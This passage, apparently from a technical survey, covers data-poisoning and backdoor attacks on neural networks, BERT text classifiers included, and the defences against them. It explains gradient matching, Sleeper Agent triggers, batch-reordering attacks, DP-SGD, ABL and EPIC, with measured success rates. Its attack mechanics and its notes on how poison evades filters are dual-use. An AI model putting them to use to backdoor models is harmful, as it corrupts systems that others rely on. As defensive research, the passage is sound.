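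The noise is less effective against poisoned gradients that repeatedly point in the same direction. Over the 391 batches of an epoch, the noise along that direction partly cancels out and adds up to about 0.015, while the 250 aligned poisoned gradients add up to about 0.20. The noise also disturbs every weight in the network. With a million weights, the noise in a single batch has a total length of about 0.8, roughly ninety times that of the clean part in the example. More noise can hide the effect of more poison, but it also makes it harder for the network to learn from the clean data.

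*Witches' Brew* (2020) tested gradient noise as a defence against a gradient-matching attack, but clipped the gradient of the whole mini-batch to save computation. This shortens the clean and poisoned parts by the same proportion, so it does not reduce the share of the update that comes from an unusually long gradient. Clipping each example's gradient separately does reduce that share, but Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, describe computing the separate gradient lengths as extremely slow. Xu and colleagues report that their training took about 2.2 times as long as usual, which they attribute to slower convergence.

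### What DP-SGD stopped in Hong's experiments

Hong and colleagues measured the gradients of backdoored images, but they did not test DP-SGD against a backdoor. They tested it against two indiscriminate attacks and one targeted attack. In the targeted attack, an attacker adds correctly labelled images or records to make the model misclassify one particular test example, without using a trigger.

The first indiscriminate attack randomly flipped labels in a dresses-versus-coats classification task. With poison equal to 40% of the clean data, it lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.8% of its clean value. Clipping at 4.0 reduced the drop to 1.1%, and adding noise did not help further.

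The defence failed to stop the other indiscriminate attack, which Jacob Steinhardt and others published in 2017. With the same amount of poison, this attack reduced the model's accuracy by 17.8% without a defence and by 21.7% with clipping at 2.0. Its 4,320 poisoned examples were 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 images of only two types of dress. Hong and colleagues call this unrealistic because such poison is easy to notice, and they found that the model fitted its decision boundary to the poison first. Identical images also produce identical gradients, which still add up after clipping.

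For the targeted attack, they trained a model on clean data, then continued training on the same data plus poison. They counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified the chosen example after any epoch of retraining and the poison had not noticeably reduced accuracy. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and for Purchase-100, a set of customer purchase records.

| Poisoned examples per attack | Model and data | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Share of accuracy lost |
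|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | None | 46.6% | – |
| One | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | Clipping at 0.1 | 9.3% | Under 10% |
| One | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | None | 50.0% | – |
| One | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Clipping at 0.1 | 21.0% | 48% |
| One | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Clipping at 0.1, noise 0.4 | 21.2% | 15% |
| Several | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | None | 100% | – |
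| Several | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | Clipping only, 0.1 to 8.0 | 94.7% or more | 1.1% at 0.1 |
| Several | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | Clipping at 4.0, noise 0.4 | 7.1% | 75% |

The defence worked best on Fashion-MNIST, where clipping at 1.0 reduced the success rate of attacks with one poisoned image to 1.3% and lowered accuracy by 4%. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three datasets, even the better setting lowered accuracy by 15%.

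Clipping alone did not stop attackers who could add several poisoned examples, but it raised the average number they needed from 1.08 at the loosest setting to 5.43 at the tightest. Hong and colleagues explain that several short gradients in the same batch can add up to a long one, and the sticker calculation suggests that they can also add up across batches. Adding noise stopped most of these attacks, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. Backdoor attackers typically use dozens or hundreds of poisoned examples, so the results for several examples are more relevant here.

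A defender may be able to use DP-SGD for only part of the training. When Hong and colleagues trained the Purchase-100 model normally and used DP-SGD only for retraining on poisoned data, the success rate of attacks with one poisoned example fell from 46.6% to 17.8%. When they used DP-SGD only for the initial training, the rate was 16.7%, even though the model had no protection during retraining. Attackers with several examples still succeeded every time in this second setup, but they needed 3.47 examples on average instead of 1.79.

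### Whether the protection comes from privacy or from clipping

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, tested whether differential privacy itself protects models, using a private training method that adds noise to the training objective and does not clip gradients. They trained logistic regression to tell the digits 3 and 5 apart, and added five mislabelled copies of a test image to the training data to make the model misclassify that image.

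A defence scores 0 if the model fully recovers from the attack and 1 if it does no better than an undefended model. The private models had median scores between 9 and 27, so they were far more vulnerable than undefended models, and the score rose as the privacy guarantee became stronger. The images that were easiest to attack were also the ones that private models most often misclassified without any attack.

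Clipping without noise gave better but uneven results. At a clipping norm of 0.2, the median score was 0.24 and accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.7%, but the clipped model was more robust than the undefended one in only 60% of cases. At 0.05, the median score was 5.67 and accuracy was 88.0%, so very tight clipping was worse than no defence. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that the success of DP-SGD in earlier work probably came from clipping. Their attack had no trigger either, and their model was linear, so the result does not establish the same for backdoors in deep networks. Proofs based on differential privacy are a separate matter because they bound what an attacker with a fixed number of examples can achieve.

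### Tests against actual backdoors

Later experiments tested DP-SGD against triggers. Hong's paper contains no such test, although Razmi and colleagues describe its results on backdoors as not promising. *HaS-Nets* (2020) tested DP-SGD on Fashion-MNIST with a small neural network, a clipping norm of 4.0 and little noise. Ordinary backdoor attacks reached an ASR of only 10% to 20%, but a variant with modified labels reached 63%, possibly because its gradients were small enough to pass through clipping unchanged. In another test with more noise, the defence resisted an attack with 1% poison, but an attack with 3% poison reached an ASR of 85.9%.

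Xu and colleagues tested text classifiers on film reviews, questions and encyclopaedia entries. Their trigger was a fixed phrase at the start of the text, and they poisoned less than 0.5% of the training data. From the attack's success rate, they subtracted the rate at which the model made the same mistake without the trigger, so their figures are slightly lower than the usual ASR. For six of nine model and dataset pairs, they found a setting that lowered the attack's success below 5% and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. In one of the best cases, a convolutional network on encyclopaedia entries, clipping alone lowered the attack's success from 94.9% to 0.8% and reduced accuracy by 0.5%.

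BERT, the largest of their models, was harder to protect. Xu and colleagues compared clipping, noise and the combination of the two on this model:

| Dataset | Attack success with clipping only | With noise only | With both | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% | 86.8% |
| Encyclopaedia entries (DBPedia) | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% | 99.2% |
| Questions (TREC) | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% | 87.4% |

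The combination worked better than either part alone on all three datasets, which suggests that clipping does not account for all of DP-SGD's effect on backdoors. With both parts, the trigger still worked on about a third to nearly half of the inputs.

Razmi and colleagues used the 4 × 4 patch trigger on CIFAR-10, training only the final layers of a ResNet50 pretrained on a large set of clean photographs. When they poisoned half the images of one class (5% of the training set) and used no defence, clean accuracy was 91.2% and the ASR was 98.1%. Against a weaker attack that poisoned a tenth of the class, one setting of DP-SGD kept the ASR at or below 1% with a clean accuracy of 88.7%. The loss of accuracy is modest, but most of the learning had already happened in pretraining, and DP-SGD affected far fewer weights than it would in training from scratch.

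The results also depended strongly on the optimiser, the learning rate and the clipping norm. Lowering the clipping norm did not always lower the ASR. Razmi and colleagues suspect that, with a small learning rate, heavy noise and a small clipping norm, the network could hardly learn the varied clean images but still picked up the repetitive trigger. A defender who does not know the attack cannot measure its ASR, so cannot easily choose good settings in advance. The best results in their comparison came from training many networks on separate parts of the data and having them vote on labels, with no added noise.

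Noise can also interfere with other defences. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their weight changes to a server. When malicious participants secretly skipped DP-SGD, the ASR was close to 100% without other defences. It was much lower when they used DP-SGD like everyone else. But according to the paper, the noise may hide the statistical signs that a server could use to recognise the poisoned updates.

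### Replacing the average with a median, a trimmed mean or SEVER

A defender can also combine gradients in a way that limits the influence of extreme values, instead of shortening them. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the per-example gradients for each weight in the network. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Both methods are common in distributed training, where a server combines gradients from many machines, some of which may be faulty. Each machine's gradient is already an average over many examples, so gradients from non-faulty machines tend to be similar, while those of individual examples vary much more.

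This variation creates a problem for rare clean examples. Suppose one weight in the parrot classifier matters mainly for green parrots, and a batch of 128 contains two of them. Each has a gradient of −0.5 for this weight, while the other 126 gradients lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and average zero. The ordinary mean is about −0.008, so the network learns a little about green parrots. The median is close to zero, and so is a trimmed mean that discards the two highest and two lowest values, so with either one the network learns almost nothing about green parrots from this batch. The arithmetic would be the same if the two images were dogs with yellow stickers.

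A method that uses only these numbers cannot distinguish 250 images with stickers from 250 images of green parrots. Clipping has a milder form of the same problem, because it shortens rather than discards the gradients of rare examples that the network still gets wrong. Oprea and Jagielski call such damage "friendly fire" and point out that overall accuracy can conceal it, since a defence may perform well on average and still fail on parts of the data with few examples.

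SEVER, which Ilias Diakonikolas and others published in 2019, scores and removes examples much as spectral signatures do, but it uses each example's gradient at the final weights instead of its representation. It also repeats the removal and retraining, so it filters the whole dataset rather than a single batch. Hong and colleagues list it among defences designed for indiscriminate attacks. Their measurements suggest that it may have difficulty with backdoors, because the poisoned gradients may no longer stand out by the time the network has learned the trigger. They also cite earlier work in which robust optimisation methods performed poorly against deliberate poisoning.

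Removing the examples with the highest loss is simpler still, but it works only if the model has trouble fitting the poisoned examples. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tested this in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* against targeted attacks that use correctly labelled poisoned examples whose gradients imitate that of a chosen test image. The poisoned examples that made the attacks succeed did not have the highest loss. Dropping high-loss examples therefore left too many of them in the training set, and it removed more clean data than the paper's gradient-based filter did.

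## 2020 to 2022: attacks that match gradients or control the order of batches

*Witches' Brew* introduced gradient matching in 2020, the attack that produced the correctly labelled poison that high-loss filtering missed. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images so that their combined gradients move the weights in the direction the attacker wants. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the batches can move the weights in a similar way using unaltered images.

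### The alignment condition

*Witches' Brew* gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage security system to classify one particular suitcase as safe, and who can alter a small share of the training images. There is no trigger, because the suitcase itself sets off the error. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore the share of attacks in which a newly trained network gives the chosen image the attacker's label.

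Suppose the target is one photograph of a dog, and the attacker wants the network to call it a parrot. Adding the photograph to the training set with the label "parrot" would work, but a label check would find it. The attacker instead alters P photographs of real parrots so that their average gradient resembles the gradient of the mislabelled dog:

∇L(target, attacker's label) ≈ (1/P) · Σ ∇L(altered image i, correct label)

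If this holds throughout training, a network that learns from the parrots also learns that the dog is a parrot. Gradient lengths change too much during training for the two sides to stay equal, so the attack matches only their direction, measured by cosine similarity. One small training step changes the attacker's loss, which is the loss on the target with the attacker's label, by about

−η · ‖∇L(training)‖ · ‖∇L(attacker)‖ · cos φ

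where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The attacker's loss falls whenever cos φ is positive and the step is small enough. *Witches' Brew* proves that if the cosine stays above some positive limit, gradient descent with suitable step sizes drives the gradient of the attacker's loss to zero.

The proof assumes this alignment, but the attacker cannot guarantee it because they match gradients on their own network. The victim's network starts from different random weights and passes through thousands of different states. *Witches' Brew* therefore measured the cosine similarity between the mini-batch gradients and the attacker's gradient in every epoch. The similarity was positive at first with or without poison. Later it turned negative in the clean network, where ordinary training pushed away from the attacker's label, but stayed positive in the poisoned one.

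### Why small changes to correctly labelled images are enough

The altered parrots already carry the label the attacker wants for the dog, so part of their gradient raises the score for "parrot" anyway. Because only their average gradient has to match, no single image needs to look or behave like the target. At a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the attacker can also adjust about 1.5 million pixel values, 3,072 in each of 500 images.

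Many small gradients can also add up to a large push. In the earlier example of a batch of 128, the mislabelled image had a gradient of length 5 and the clean images had gradients of length 0.1. If 500 altered parrot images also have gradients of length 0.1, each with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the attacker's direction, then in one epoch they push the weights 500 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 10 units in that direction, as much as two mislabelled dog images. Clipping gradients at 0.1 would shrink the push from the dog images but not the push from the parrot images.

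The need for alignment also gives defenders something to work with, and Yang and colleagues built their filter, EPIC, on it.

### How often gradient matching worked

On CIFAR-10, *Witches' Brew* poisoned 1% of the training images and changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, with ten targets and eight newly trained networks for each. The best earlier method succeeded in 42.5%, and feature collision, which makes the poisoned images resemble the target in the network's representations, in 1.3%.

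The attack succeeded less often on the 2020 benchmark of poisoning attacks, which halves the permitted pixel change and uses 100 fixed scenarios. It worked in 45% of cases, or 55% when the attacker prepared the poison on four networks. Poison prepared on ResNet-18 worked in 8% of cases against VGG11, a network with a different design. Preparing it on a mix of designs that included VGG11 raised this to 35%.

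Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. It succeeded in 80% of trials against ResNet-18 with 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel values changed by at most 8. It was also tested five times against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model the attacker could not see. The attacker's label was among the top five predictions in all five runs but ranked first in only one. Those runs used more poison (0.1%) and larger pixel changes (up to 32).

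Random cropping and flipping during training reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker had not planned for them, but the rate was 91% when the attacker had.

These averages can hide large differences between targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) measured the success of gradient matching separately for 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10. It also proposed metrics for how hard each image is to attack. A defender can compute these from a clean model without knowing the attack.

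### Sleeper Agent: a backdoor whose trigger never appears in training

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extended gradient matching from one target image to a backdoor. It replaced the target's gradient with the average gradient over many images of one class that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. In the sticker example, the gradient of the poisoned parrot images would match that of dog images that have a yellow sticker and the label "parrot". No training image would contain a sticker, because the attacker adds it only at test time.

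With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (1%) and pixel changes of at most 16, the ASR against ResNet-18 was 85.3%, and clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 92.2%. Two earlier clean-label backdoors had an average ASR of about 4% under the same restrictions across three network designs. The ASR fell to 72.5% with 250 poisoned images, 49.8% with 100 and 24.7% with 50. Hiding the trigger therefore seems to make the attack much weaker, since the attack with carefully selected images described earlier reached 91.8% with 50. With 500 images but pixel changes of at most 8, the ASR was 37.3%.

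On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images gave an ASR of 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2. Accuracy also fell by about two and three percentage points respectively, which a defender might notice. On CIFAR-10, poison prepared on a single ResNet-18 gave an ASR of only about 30% on other architectures, while poison prepared on several architectures averaged 53.6% on ones the attacker had not used.

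Souri and colleagues warn that the attack can work on almost every triggered image or on only a few. They attribute much of this variation to the choice of classes, because a large object can dominate the picture even when the trigger is present.

### Which defences these attacks weaken

Checking labels fails against both attacks, as it does against any clean-label attack. Searching the training data for a repeated pattern does not help either, because the trigger is absent. The evidence on representations is more mixed. In *Witches' Brew*, the poisoned images lay among the clean ones, and filters did little better than guessing. Souri and colleagues tested several defences against their backdoor on CIFAR-10:

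| Defence | How it works | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| Spectral signatures | Removes outlying representations | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Activation clustering | Removes suspicious clusters | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| DP-SGD | Clips gradients and adds noise | 13.1% | 70.0% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of training images | 69.8% | 91.3% |
| STRIP | Rejects suspicious inputs at test time | 62.7% | 92.2% |

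Spectral signatures more than halved the ASR while lowering accuracy by about two points, so the poisoned images did leave some trace in the representations. The backdoor still worked on over a third of triggered images. Activation clustering and DP-SGD weakened it further, but each lowered accuracy by about twenty points. *Witches' Brew* found a similar trade-off with gradient noise, where enough noise to push the success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by over twenty points.

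Souri and colleagues chose to poison the images with the longest gradients, which made the attack stronger. This choice may also have made the poison easier to limit with DP-SGD, because there may have been more to clip than in the parrot calculation.

Gradient matching remains a standard test for defences. Han and colleagues chose it in 2026 as one of three representative clean-label attacks. *Checkerboard* (2026) lists Sleeper Agent among the attacks that use a trained model to optimise their poison, as most of the strongest clean-label attacks do. The attack in *Checkerboard* calculates its trigger from a formula and needs neither data nor a trained model.

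### Why the order of batches matters

Shumailov and colleagues studied an attacker who controls which images the network trains on and when, without changing any image or label. The attacker can change the order of whole batches (reordering), move images between batches so that each still appears once per epoch (reshuffling), or repeat some images and leave others out (replacement).

Order matters because each step moves the weights, and the next gradient depends on where they are. Over an epoch of N batches, the weights become

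θ(N+1) = θ(1) − η · Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ + η² · Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼ∇Lₖ + higher-order terms

Here Lⱼ is the loss on batch j and Hⱼ is its matrix of second derivatives, both taken at the starting weights. Of the two sums, only the second depends on the order of the batches, because it combines each Hⱼ with the gradients of the batches before it.

A network with a single weight shows the effect. Let batch A have the loss (θ − 1)²/2 and batch B the loss 3(θ + 1)²/2, and start at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.1 and then to −0.23. If B comes first, it moves to −0.3 and then to −0.17. The first sum gives −0.20 for both orders, and the second-order term adds −0.03 when A comes first and +0.03 when B does.

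LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, argues that these differences largely cancel under random shuffling but add up when the order is consistent. In a modular arithmetic experiment, two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy, compared with 0.30% for random shuffling of the same examples. LeDoux studied only a small mathematical task in this preprint and did not test backdoors. Researchers have since varied when poisoned documents reach a language model.

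The second-order term takes a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues ordered the data by loss instead. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 32, reordering lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. With reshuffling, accuracy peaked at 31% or less in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only collecting the data.

Reordering did almost no harm when the contents of the batches changed every epoch. Accuracy stayed within two points of normal, although fresh random cropping may explain part of the recovery. Reshuffling still held accuracy to about 35% or less. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) supports this result with a theoretical analysis of how reshuffling by an adversary slows convergence.

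Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, found a much smaller effect when the attacker chose the order of only 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Accuracy after five epochs fell from 95.9% to 95.0%. This result comes from single runs, and the attacker had full access to the model. Li, Qiu and colleagues did not try to plant a backdoor.

### How clean images can imitate a poisoned batch

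Shumailov and colleagues' backdoor uses replacement and does not depend on the second-order term. The attacker computes the update that a batch of triggered images would produce, then supplies a batch of clean images that produces a similar one. This works because the training code uses only the average gradient, and very different batches can have similar averages. CIFAR-10 has about 10¹¹⁵ possible batches of 32 images, so finding the best match is infeasible, but rough matches were enough for most networks to learn the backdoor within three to five chosen batches.

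Such a match is possible only if the clean gradients vary in all the directions that the attacker needs. For example, if every clean gradient had the form (x, 2x), no average of them could equal (1, 1).

The property also matters outside backdoor research. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) analyses when one dataset can produce the same updates as another, which would let a trainer give a false account of the data used. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the substitute batches as having nearly the same effect as the originals and measures the remaining error as a distance between the resulting weights.

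Shumailov and colleagues report that their trigger worked on 99% of CIFAR-10 test images when they altered the training data. With only clean images, it worked on 91% (±13) when the attacker had access to the model and 68% (±19) when the attacker did not. The last two figures come from different batch sizes, which exaggerates the value of access at some settings and hides it at others:

| Batch size | Altered images | Clean images, with access to the model | Clean images, without access |
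|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.7% | 91.0% (±13.0) | 56.3% (±19.6) |
| 64 | 99.6% | 77.1% (±17.0) | 48.8% (±23.3) |
| 128 | 99.7% | 69.5% (±20.7) | 68.1% (±18.6) |

The ranges are standard deviations across target classes, so the backdoor worked far better for some classes than for others. The percentages include test images that already belong to the target class, so a network without a backdoor scores about 10%.

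The trigger in these tests was a flag-like pattern that affected 30% of the image. A second trigger of the same strength, made of nine white lines, reached only 22% to 34% with access to the model and 16% to 18% without. Shumailov and colleagues observe that the method controls what the network predicts when it makes a mistake on inputs far from its training data. This suits a large, unnatural trigger better than a small sticker. All the figures in the table come from one network design, VGG16, on one dataset.

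*Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) builds on this attack. The attacker chooses the settings of the random image changes that training normally applies, rather than choosing among clean batches, so that the resulting batch has the desired gradient. The paper reports that this is considerably more efficient than the random search of Shumailov and colleagues, and the images still look like ordinary augmented ones.

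### How much the attacker has to control

In an ordering attack, the attacker has to interfere with the data on its way to the model, whereas the usual threat model only assumes that the attacker can contribute images to a dataset. Shumailov and colleagues list places where this interference could happen, including the operating system, the disk, distributed storage and the software that draws random batches. In large projects, different organisations may run these parts. An attacker without access to the model also has to train a second network alongside it on the same batches.

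This gives the attacker much more control than gradient matching requires. An attacker who controls the disk could often alter the images in transit instead, and doing so worked on almost every test image in the same experiments. The advantage of using clean images is that both the stored dataset and the delivered images pass inspection.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) judged that an attacker would be unlikely to succeed in steering training to one exact set of weights by reordering the data. A backdoor is an easier goal, since many different sets of weights can contain it.

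### Making the order checkable

Filters for poisoned examples find nothing here, because every example is genuine. Records of who supplied each image do not help either. LeDoux adds that even the gradient statistics within batches looked the same under structured and random orders. A defender has to check which examples entered which batch.

A simple first check is to count how often each image appears in an epoch. Normally each appears once, so repeated or missing images would reveal that some had been replaced. Five chosen batches of 32 contain up to 160 repeated images, which an exact count would find even among 50,000. The count would not detect attacks that only reorder batches or reshuffle images, because each image would still appear once.

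A stronger check is to derive the order of the batches from a seed, a number from which a public algorithm generates the whole sequence. Shumailov and colleagues call for developers to show where the randomness in their batches came from, and several verification schemes contain parts of a solution. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a trainer can commit to a random seed in advance. In the public mode of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the seed and the step number fully determine the sampling.

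The attacker must not choose the seed, or they could try many seeds and keep one that gives a favourable order. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) selects batches using randomness shared by the parties. The order should also change every epoch, because LeDoux found that even a random order had a strong effect when training repeated it.

The defender then needs evidence that the model received the prescribed batches. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes recording the indices of the examples used at each step in a signed hash tree, which combines short fingerprints of many records into a single fingerprint that changes if any record is later altered. The defender can recompute the expected batches from the seed and compare them with the recorded indices without repeating the training.

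That comparison is only as reliable as the software that writes the record. A compromised disk could deliver different images under the right indices, so a trusted component has to fingerprint the images as they reach the model. If the attacker controls the training software, the record may be false, and the defender has to repeat some of the training steps. Different graphics processors can give slightly different results for the same step, so *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* also controls rounding during training.

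## 2021 to 2026: separating or dropping suspect examples while training runs

A record of the batch order exposes an attacker who rearranges clean data, but it does not detect poisoned examples already in the dataset. From 2021, researchers developed defences that score every example while the network trains and need no trusted examples to start from. The score may be the example's loss, its gradient or the network's uncertainty about it. The defence then drops the suspicious examples, unlearns them or trains on them without their labels. These scores change during training, so a poisoned example that stands out in one epoch can look ordinary in another.

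### How the loss on a poisoned example changes

Hong and colleagues found in 2020 that the gradients of poisoned examples are unusually large at first but shrink once the network has learned the trigger. In 2021, another group based a defence on the low loss that accompanies these small gradients.

If the network gives an example's label the probability p, the loss on that example is −log p, and training on it pushes up that label's score in proportion to 1 − p. Both the loss and the push shrink as p rises. The invented values below show how a dog with a yellow sticker and an ordinary parrot, both labelled "parrot", can swap order on these two measures.

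| Stage of training | Dog with a sticker | Ordinary parrot |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ten classes | p = 0.10, loss 2.30 | p = 0.10, loss 2.30 |
| Clean classes partly learned, trigger still new | p = 0.01, loss 4.61 | p = 0.60, loss 0.51 |
| Trigger learned | p = 0.99, loss 0.01 | p = 0.80, loss 0.22 |
| End of training | p = 0.99, loss 0.01 | p = 0.99, loss 0.01 |

Hong's network had already learned the clean classes before it was trained on poisoned data, so the measurements began in the second row, where the dog has the longer gradient. A network trained on poisoned data from scratch may go almost directly from the first row to the third, because the sticker is easier to learn than the appearance of parrots. A filter that drops high-loss examples would remove the dog in the second row but keep it in the third. A filter that drops low-loss examples would do the reverse, and neither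 would work in the last row.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured this for training from scratch. They ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison and plotted the average loss on clean and poisoned examples. The poisoned loss fell much faster in the first few epochs for all nine attacks, and for six it was almost zero after two epochs. It also tended to fall faster for attacks with a higher ASR. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, since a trigger that is hard to learn either works less well or needs more poison.

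Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, found that the gap between clean and poisoned examples shrinks considerably towards the end of training, as the network becomes confident about clean examples too. They also found a smaller gap in the first epochs when the poison rate was lower, because the network took longer to learn the trigger. The early gap may therefore be smaller in the sticker example, whose poison rate of 0.5% is a twentieth of the rate in Li's loss curves. Attacks can still be effective at that rate, since four of the six that Li and colleagues tried had an ASR of nearly 100%.

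### Unlearning the examples with the lowest loss

Li and colleagues give two reasons why a defender cannot simply wait a few epochs and delete the examples with the lowest loss. First, poisoned examples have a low loss only on average, so some with a high loss survive, and for some attacks 50 or 100 survivors are enough to implant the backdoor. Second, if the defender waits beyond about epoch 20, many clean examples also have a low loss.

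Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), widens the gap before using it, and then reverses the training on a small number of suspects:

1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, train on all the data with the loss sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where ℓ is the ordinary loss on an example and γ is 0.5.
2. Rank all the examples by loss and isolate the lowest 1%.
3. For the remaining epochs, lower the loss on the other 99% while raising it on the isolated examples.

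Step 1 reverses the sign of the loss whenever ℓ drops below 0.5, which happens when the network gives the label a probability above about 61%. The update then raises that example's loss, so the loss on clean examples stays near the threshold. Poisoned examples are subject to the same reversal, but their loss falls so fast that it drops below the threshold anyway. In a test with a small patch trigger, few of the isolated examples were poisoned when the reversal was left out.

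Step 3 minimises

L = average ℓ(remaining examples) − average ℓ(isolated examples)

The minus sign turns gradient descent into gradient ascent for the isolated examples, so the network unlearns the connection between their trigger and their label. The remaining 99% may still contain thousands of poisoned examples that teach the same connection. Li and colleagues expected the effect of a few isolated poisoned examples to outweigh the effect of those that remain, because all the poisoned examples share one target class.

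In the paper's tests, ABL lowered the ASR of a patch trigger from 100% to 3.0% when 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, with a clean accuracy of 86.1%. Across ten attacks, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 83.6% without a defence. When the attacker poisoned half the dataset with the patch, unlearning only 1% of the images reduced the ASR to 5.0%. ABL was weaker against Blend, which overlays a faint second picture on the whole image. There it left an ASR of 16.2% in the main test, 27.3% when half the data was poisoned and 62.3% when 70% was.

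Only discarding the suspects would have been much less effective. In another test with the patch trigger, Li and colleagues isolated 20% of the data, twice the poison rate, discarded it and continued to train all layers on the rest. The ASR was still 99.1%, because the backdoor was already in the weights. Training a new network from scratch on the same remaining data lowered it to 11.2%.

ABL assumes that the isolated share is much smaller than the poison rate, which is not true in the sticker example. ABL would isolate one per cent of the 50,000 images, or 500, but only 250 carry a sticker. Even with a perfect ranking, the network would unlearn 250 clean images, probably the easiest ones in the dataset.

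### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

Low loss does not reliably identify the poisoned images in gradient-matching attacks, in which correctly labelled images imitate the gradient of a mislabelled target. To find a different signal, Yang and colleagues first worked out which of these images make an attack succeed. They tried different combinations of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images to find the smallest subset that was enough. When the network was trained from scratch, this subset contained only about 40 images, or 8%. Removing them stopped the attack even though the other 460 remained.

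In transfer learning, where the victim takes a pretrained network and trains only a new last layer, about 90% were effective. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of values an attacker has to match. The gradient of a whole network has so many values that a small change to the pixels can bring it close to the target's for only some photographs. The gradient of the last layer has far fewer and is easier to match. Some of the difference may also come from the attacks used. The experiments used gradient matching against training from scratch and Bullseye Polytope against transfer learning. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target's representation with those of poisoned images.

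High-loss filtering misses the effective poisoned images because each is still a recognisable photograph with its correct label. At different points in training, their representations lay among those of their own class, among those of the target's class, or near the boundary between the two.

The gradients of effective images have few neighbours. Each image starts from a different photograph, and during training its gradient moves from its own class towards the target's along a different path from the others. After a few epochs it resembles neither the gradients of ordinary parrot images nor those of the other effective images. The gradients of ineffective images barely move away from their class, so they stay in large groups.

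Yang and colleagues' defence, EPIC, finds such examples with medoids. The medoid of a group is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Unlike an average, it is always a real example. EPIC works as follows:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, a short substitute for the full per-example gradient.
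3. In each class, choose a set of medoids, amounting to 10% to 30% of the data, that makes the distances from all examples to their nearest medoid as small as possible.
4. Assign every example to its nearest medoid, and drop each medoid to which no other example belongs.
5. Train on the rest, and repeat from step 2 every few epochs.

Finding the best set of medoids is computationally infeasible, so EPIC adds them one at a time, always choosing the one that improves the set most. Suppose a class has seven examples whose gradients are single numbers: 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30. The best three medoids are 1, 11 and 30. The first two each have two other examples assigned to them, while 30 has none, so EPIC drops 30. With only two medoids, 30 would share one with 10, 11 and 12, and EPIC would keep it. Using more medoids therefore catches more poison but also isolates more clean examples.

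Yang and colleagues' results for gradient matching with 1% poison show this trade-off. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 45% of cases and clean accuracy was 95.0%. Choosing 10% of the data as medoids reduced the success rate to 2.3% and accuracy to 92.5%, and choosing 30% reduced them to 0.7% and 87.1%. Spectral signatures kept accuracy at 93.0% but left a success rate of 10%, while DP-SGD reduced the success rate to 2% but lowered accuracy to 80.7%. In transfer learning, EPIC lowered the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1% without losing accuracy.

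Sleeper Agent, the backdoor built on gradient matching, was harder to stop. EPIC lowered its attack success rate from 78.5% to 11.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%. Yang and colleagues also prove that training on the remaining examples proceeds almost as it would on the full set if dropping the others changes the overall gradient only slightly. The theorem concerns the training loss and does not limit what an attacker can achieve.

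EPIC depends on the poisoned examples differing from one another. If the class above had another example at 31, the medoid at 30 would no longer be alone in its cluster, and EPIC would keep both. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade the defence by creating clusters of effective poisoned images, though they expect this to take great effort in clean-label attacks. A simple dirty-label attack may need no extra effort, because 250 photographs with the same sticker and the same wrong label are likely to produce similar gradients. Their main experiments do not include such an attack.

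### Learning the images before the labels

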